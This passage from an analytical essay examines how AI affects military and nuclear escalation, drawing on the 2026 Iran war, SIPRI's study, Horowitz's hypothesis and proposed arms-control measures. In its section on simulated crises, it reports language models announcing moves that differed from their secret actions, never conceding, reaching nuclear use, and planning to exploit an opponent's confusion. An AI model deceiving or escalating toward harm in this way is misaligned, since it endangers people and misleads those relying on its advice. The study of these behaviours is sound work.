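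Killing a leader can also remove the limits that leader imposed. Khamenei had capped the range of Iran's missiles at 2,000 kilometres. On 20 March, Iran fired two ballistic missiles towards the American and British base on Diego Garcia, about 4,000 kilometres away. *Iran's ayatollah pushes the nuclear limits* (Isfahani, 2026), an opinion article for Newsweek, attributes the launch to commanders acting for an absent leader. Khamenei's son and successor, Mojtaba, had not appeared in any verified photograph or recording by November. In October his website reported an order, issued in his name, to answer threats "with no geographical limit".

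Isfahani thinks that Iran now wants a nuclear weapon and long-range missiles to carry it. Zamirirad (2026), in *Irans Nukleardoktrin im Wandel*, describes a more cautious shift, from "calculated latency" to "calculated ambiguity". If the war pushed Iran towards a bomb, then conventional superiority increased an opponent's interest in nuclear weapons. But some of this rethinking began before Khamenei's death. INSS's *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons* reports that Ali Shamkhani, an adviser to Khamenei, said in October 2025 that with hindsight he would have supported building a bomb in the 1990s.

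Iran had no nuclear weapons in February, so the war cannot show how a nuclear-armed state would react to an attack on its leaders. A nuclear-armed state might prepare for such an attack. The Soviet Union, for example, built a system called Perimeter so that it could retaliate even if its leaders were dead. Accounts of how it worked differ, but in most of them, as Horowitz explains, the system looked for signs of a nuclear attack and tried to reach the General Staff. If nobody answered, it passed launch authority to local commanders.

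A fast conventional campaign could make it more attractive for governments to delegate launch authority to commanders, which carries its own risk. If a government gives ten commanders permission to launch, and each has an independent 0.5 percent chance of doing so by mistake in a crisis, the chance that at least one does is about 5 percent. A government that delegates this authority because it fears leadership strikes therefore creates danger before anyone attempts such a strike.

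### SIPRI's account of escalation outside nuclear systems

SIPRI's 2025 study, by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer, examines military AI that has no formal connection to nuclear weapons. It distinguishes deliberate escalation from inadvertent escalation, in which a state crosses a rival's threshold without expecting to, and accidental escalation, which results from a mistake or an unauthorised act.

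Decision-support software is one way AI can contribute to escalation. Even software that only organises information can push a commander towards a dangerous conclusion through its wording or layout. Software that predicts or recommends has more influence, and an officer may be unable to check its reasoning in time. Like Goldfarb and Lindsay, the study concludes that AI can be trusted to work out where a missile will land but not how determined an adversary is.

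The other path to escalation is that conventional weapons able to find and destroy nuclear launchers could tempt either side to strike early. Escalation is a danger even when nobody intends to attack nuclear forces, because states often use the same equipment for conventional and nuclear war. American early-warning satellites detect conventional as well as nuclear missiles, and Russia's Iskander launcher can fire either. Attacking such equipment could look like preparation for nuclear war, as in Lin's satellite example.

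A misreading is most dangerous where missiles are ready to launch within minutes, as in Russia and the United States. SIPRI expects more delay, and so less risk, in China and India because they typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime. That protection may be weakening in China, which is building the means to launch a counterstrike on warning of an attack.

The study, which describes itself as a first step, proposes possible mechanisms but does not estimate how likely they are. Its argument about shared equipment is the most convincing because it does not depend on the software failing.

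### Horowitz's second-strike hypothesis

Horowitz predicts that states confident in their second strike will be the most careful with AI uses that could cause escalation at machine speed. These states gain little from automation that acts a few minutes sooner and have much to lose if it fails.

Some American choices are consistent with this view. The United States decided not to develop its new B-21 bomber as an uncrewed nuclear aircraft. In 2016 the general in charge of its bombers said he liked having a "man in the loop", particularly for nuclear missions. In its 2022 nuclear policy, the Pentagon also promised to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

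Russia fits the hypothesis less well. It has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, yet it has been developing Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed underwater vehicle that would reportedly operate autonomously. Horowitz attributes Russia's interest to its conventional weakness and calls Russia a "large caveat" to his argument that states will avoid such weapons. The explanation is reasonable, but conventional weakness is a different cause from doubt about retaliation. If analysts can cite it whenever a secure state takes a risk, the hypothesis becomes very hard to disprove.

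Horowitz himself suggests another possible cause. Autocratic leaders often distrust their soldiers and may prefer machines that cannot disobey. North Korea is an autocracy with a small, vulnerable nuclear force, so automation there would fit either explanation.

It would be evidence against the hypothesis if a secure democracy let software launch nuclear weapons, or if vulnerable states consistently kept people in charge while secure ones automated. China could provide the best test because its forces are growing. If Horowitz is right, China's interest in risky automation should fall as its missiles become harder to destroy. If that interest kept rising, it would count against the hypothesis. Researchers would have to judge a state's confidence separately from its use of AI, or the argument would be circular.

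Public promises offer only a little evidence so far, because there are only nine nuclear-armed states and promises are easy to make. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine have said in some form that humans will stay in control of nuclear use. The two exceptions are North Korea, as Horowitz would expect, and Israel. But Pakistan, which he also thinks might be tempted, has made the promise.

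If the hypothesis is correct, American software that makes other countries' launchers easier to find would make those countries less confident in their own forces, and so more willing to adopt the automation that Americans fear.

### Language models in simulated crises

Much of the public alarm about AI and nuclear war comes from games in which language models play national leaders. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another, and each against itself, in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the game occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one and told only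 that player.

| Share of each model's games in which it reached | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated crisis games between AI models, according to King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026). All-out war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the simulation's accident rule escalated two of GPT-5.2's lesser nuclear attacks to all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in games without a deadline but used them in every game with one. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines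 may not explain the whole change.

Jensen and colleagues got much less alarming results from eight models. They asked each model for a single recommendation in 76 kinds of crisis, varying the country and the wording and repeating every question five times. The models recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time, though they recommended threatening to use them in roughly 8 to 22 percent of answers. All five repetitions produced the same answer for only 43 percent of the crisis questions.

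The two results conflict less than they seem to. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, with two decisions per turn. If each decision carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, about 47 percent of games would include it. Differences in design probably explain the rest of the gap, since Payne's models faced opponents who threatened and deceived them, while Jensen's only answered one question.

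Small changes in the setup can also make models escalate much less. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) had a small model, Mistral-7B, play eight countries for 14 simulated days, with ten games for each version. They scored each action from −2 for peaceful steps to 60 for nuclear attack. The average score was 6.37 at the model's normal level of randomness. Reducing the randomness almost to zero lowered it by 48 percent, to 3.33. Adding an instruction of fewer than 50 words to think about de-escalation lowered it by 57 percent, to 2.76, and nuclear actions fell from an average of 0.08 per country per game, or about six across the ten games, to none.

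Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models are premature. Their experiment shows that a frightening result can depend on careless instructions. But it used one weak model and did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so a lower score could mean wiser advice or just giving in. And if fifty words can make a model more peaceful, other wording could presumably make it more aggressive.

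We can learn little about narrow military AI from these studies. A program that counts vehicles does not choose between surrender and nuclear war, and nobody can make it more cautious by asking it to reflect. It can contribute to a disaster by giving people wrong or misleading information, but the games did not test this. They also had no human players facing the same choices, and the models Payne used are well behind those of late 2026. The studies are more relevant to language models inside broader platforms, where an officer might ask for options. Singer thinks no leader would follow such advice against their own judgment. A reader commented on his article that leaders would surely want to consult a brilliant adviser, even if they made the decision themselves.

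### Measures that might keep the benefits

Human control of nuclear launch is the easiest measure to agree on. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. The American defence authorisation act for 2025 also calls for a human in the loop. Singer thinks Biden and Xi agreed so easily because neither would have considered the alternative. The statement is still useful as a precedent, and Horowitz points out that a broader agreement would rule out automatic retaliation systems. But he expects the states least sure of their forces, whose signatures would matter most, to be the least willing to sign.

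The Arms Control Association calls human control necessary but "woefully insufficient". A rule about who gives the final order does not correct a false warning or a misleading assessment, or extend a six-minute deadline. SIPRI suggests training officers to question the software and having them check its information against other sources. It also says states may need several people to approve each step before nuclear use. These measures would protect more of the process, but each takes time, so they work best alongside a policy of waiting.

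Hotlines and advance notice of exercises could reduce misreadings between governments. Horowitz groups them with other confidence-building measures, informal steps that rivals take to avoid a war neither wants. He also proposes an "autonomous incidents agreement", modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, which included rules for notification and sharing information. Governments would tell one another about autonomous systems they were deploying and discuss accidents involving them. The agreement would be much better suited to handling an incident in which a drone boat rams a foreign warship than a nuclear crisis, though such an incident could lead to a nuclear crisis.

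Nobody can tell from outside whether software or a person steered the boat, so a government could blame a deliberate attack on a malfunction. Similarly, in Payne's games, models whose moves had escalated by accident sometimes planned to exploit the opponent's confusion instead of clearing it up. Notice before the boat sails is therefore worth more than an explanation after a collision, because the government has nothing to excuse yet. Governments would also hesitate to describe their systems in enough detail to be believed, since a rival might use the details to copy or defeat those systems. Horowitz expects such an agreement to work best in peacetime, and credits the 1972 agreement with only a mild reduction in the risk of accidental war.

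Singer would rather limit the weapons that shorten decisions, starting with boost-glide missiles. Missiles are easier to limit by treaty than software because inspectors can count them. But such a limit would not cover the fast conventional targeting seen in Iran, and governments have little reason to give that up while they think it wins wars. They could still reduce the nuclear danger it creates by keeping the satellites and command posts for nuclear forces separate from those for conventional war, and by telling rivals which are which. That would be expensive, and each side would have to trust the other to use the information to avoid the nuclear sites and satellites rather than attack them.
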